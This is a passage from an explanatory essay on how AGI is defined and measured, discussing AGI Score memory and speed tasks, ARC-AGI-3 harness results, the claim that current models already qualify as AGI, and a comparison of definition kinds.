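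The available speed figures don't measure the ten simple abilities timed in the AGI Score. Business Standard reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75. The AGI Score times responses such as pressing a key when an arrow appears, and includes any time spent "thinking". A model that cut its response time from 20 seconds to 10 would gain no points if a person needed half a second.

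Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that speed also depends on how testers connect the model. The model solved the same 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting with both harnesses. TNW reports that on those combinations, runs with preserved reasoning were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A speed score for "Astra" would therefore be incomplete without a description of the harness.

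### A person with a notebook

Long-term memory is the hardest category to judge, because testers must decide what counts as memory before measuring it. It is also the category where a newer model could gain the most points.

An assistant might write a summary after every conversation. When its user asks what they decided yesterday, it looks up the summary and answers correctly. Its underlying model hasn't changed since training and has no other record of the conversation. Does the assistant have long-term memory?

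Hendrycks and colleagues would probably say that the notes hide a lack of memory, since they regard long inputs and document searches as workarounds for it.

Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant together with any tools built into it. They argue that separating a model from the rest of its system is becoming impractical, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. A test of the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too. They define memory by how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately, regardless of the mechanism.

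But they don't accept every tool in every test. They say that if a system answers history questions by searching the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The two groups therefore agree that a test of factual knowledge should exclude search engines. It is harder to decide whether a system may use a record it made of its own past.

Someone with severe amnesia who can't form new memories but keeps a careful notebook is in a similar position. If testers take the notebook away, she can't say what happened yesterday. If they let her keep it and give everyone else one too, she may answer as well as anyone. Both results are correct, but a doctor diagnosing her has good reason to choose the first test, while an employer deciding whether she can keep track of appointments has good reason to choose the second.

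The notebook doesn't help equally with everything, though. The table applies it to some of the memory tasks in the AGI Score.

| Task | How well the notebook works |
|---|---|
| Repeating a phone number or a limerick | Very well, if she copied it down |
| Following a preference without a reminder | Well, if she rereads her notes before each job |
| Carrying out a procedure she learned last week | Slowly, by following written steps |
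| Explaining a film character's motives | Only if her notes cover the right details |
| Naming someone from their voice | Poorly, because voices are hard to describe in words |

She has to predict what will matter later and know when there is something to look up. People with ordinary memories often recall details that seemed unimportant at the time. They also get better with practice in ways they couldn't write down.

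An AI system can have a much better notebook than hers. It could save complete recordings and search them in seconds, so it might pass every task in the table. It would then be hard to say what its memory for events still lacked. But learning a skill can take more than a record of experience, which was not enough for leading models in Epoch AI's card-game experiment.

ARC-AGI-3 also offers some experimental evidence, since its Standard harness in effect gives the model a notebook. Astra scored 62.7% with only the notes it chose to keep and 99.9% with its earlier reasoning preserved. The gap supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that workarounds can fall short. It also supports the view of Burnell and colleagues that testers should examine the whole system, because the same model performed very differently in different systems. Neither harness tests long-term storage as Hendrycks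 and colleagues define it, because the notes and the reasoning only have to last for one environment.

A definition of what a system can do should probably count built-in notes if the tests are demanding enough. The notes should be a general feature of the product, as Chollet's rule requires of a harness. Testers should ask about details that seemed unimportant when they came up, and check whether the system improves with practice. The human comparison group should have notebooks too. To find out why a system fails, or whether its model can learn, testers should also test the model without notes.

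Whether notes count as memory could have a large effect on the AGI Score. If a system had GPT-5's scores in the other nine domains, and its notes were enough to earn full marks for memory storage, its total would be 67% with the notes counted and 57% without them.

### The case that current models already qualify

In February 2026, four academics at UC San Diego, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in *Nature* that current AI models already qualify as AGI. The most persuasive argument for that conclusion is that people can be generally intelligent without having every ability on a list, so a machine that has enough of them should count too. Everyone is weak at something, and few people are above the median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties. A person who is blind or has amnesia can still be generally intelligent.

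There is a strong case that current models have enough of the required abilities. GPT-5 earned nearly full marks for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and few educated adults could match it across all three. The case became stronger during 2026. In the spring, leading models scored below 1% on unfamiliar games that people find manageable, but by September Astra was solving most of those games, even on the Standard harness.

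Aguilera Briones considers a version of this argument based on work, in which it may be unfair to insist that a system match an educated adult's memory or solve artificial puzzles if it already does most of what that adult is paid to do. Critics, who often accuse AI companies of lowering the standard for AGI, can also raise it until no useful system could meet it.

One reply, only partly convincing, is that a person's weakness is usually an exception among their abilities, while GPT-5 scored below half marks in five of the ten domains. A person with a poor memory, limited sight and slow reactions would need a lot of help, but few people would say that such a person lacked general intelligence.

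A better reply is that a language model's strengths predict its untested abilities less reliably than a person's do. Marcus applies this to Astra, which he expects to do best where software can check the answer. Further testing could prove him wrong, but his prediction explains why success on a set of games doesn't settle the matter.

Aguilera Briones also objects that supporters can choose the tasks after seeing what the systems do well, which a list fixed in advance would prevent.

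The argument from human weaknesses succeeds against definitions that require full marks in every category. It also shows that current models are general in the sense that they aren't narrow. It doesn't show that they match a well-educated adult, because that also depends on which abilities they lack. A supporter of Chen and colleagues' conclusion could reasonably answer that general intelligence never required matching an adult, but then the dispute is about the definition.

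### One claim under five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones set out to study exactly this problem, by comparing how different kinds of definition judge the same claim. He rates an example of each kind as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Test:** competent testers could agree on whether a system passes.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires a range of abilities fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions.
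- **Autonomy:** it states whether a system must act on its own initiative.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the people or standard to compare the system with.
- **Stability:** results remain comparable over time.

He doesn't add up the ratings, because he thinks a total would hide the disagreements he wants to show. He then applies the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, a claim he composed from common arguments.

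| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
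| Psychometric, such as the AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficient learning, such as ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

He also includes the view that AGI has no single useful definition, which gives no verdict.

The claim succeeds only under the definition with the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones traces the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". The claim requires a system to beat such a person at many tasks, which the claim's supporters can choose, while the AGI Score requires it to match the person across the whole range of abilities. A listener may therefore have the harder standard in mind when the speaker has given evidence only for the easier one.

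His comparison also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check and who may change the rules. These questions mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which at first let OpenAI decide when it had reached AGI, although the decision affected Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. Aguilera Briones does not infer their motives, but the changes show that a disputed definition can be an awkward basis for a contract.

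The ratings are the judgement of one person, who also chose the definitions and wrote the criteria and the claim. He acknowledges that independent raters might disagree, that wider use of his approach would benefit his own research programme, and that all three "no" verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025.

The verdict on efficient learning is the most outdated. It relied on the 24% score on ARC-AGI-2, which came from a competition entry. ARC Prize says such entries run under strict limits on computing power, so the score didn't measure the best models even at the time. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are much stronger evidence that a system can learn efficiently.

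They also cast doubt on the "high" rating for ARC-AGI's test. Aguilera Briones gives that rating when competent testers could agree on whether a system meets the definition. Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, but the organisation that runs the test says this doesn't establish AGI. Testers can agree on a system's score, but no score on ARC-AGI-3 would require them to agree that the system is AGI.

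No newer result has replaced the psychometric assessment of GPT-5. Its score of zero for memory storage still supports the conclusion that it doesn't meet the psychometric definition, but Astra has no published score in any of the ten domains.
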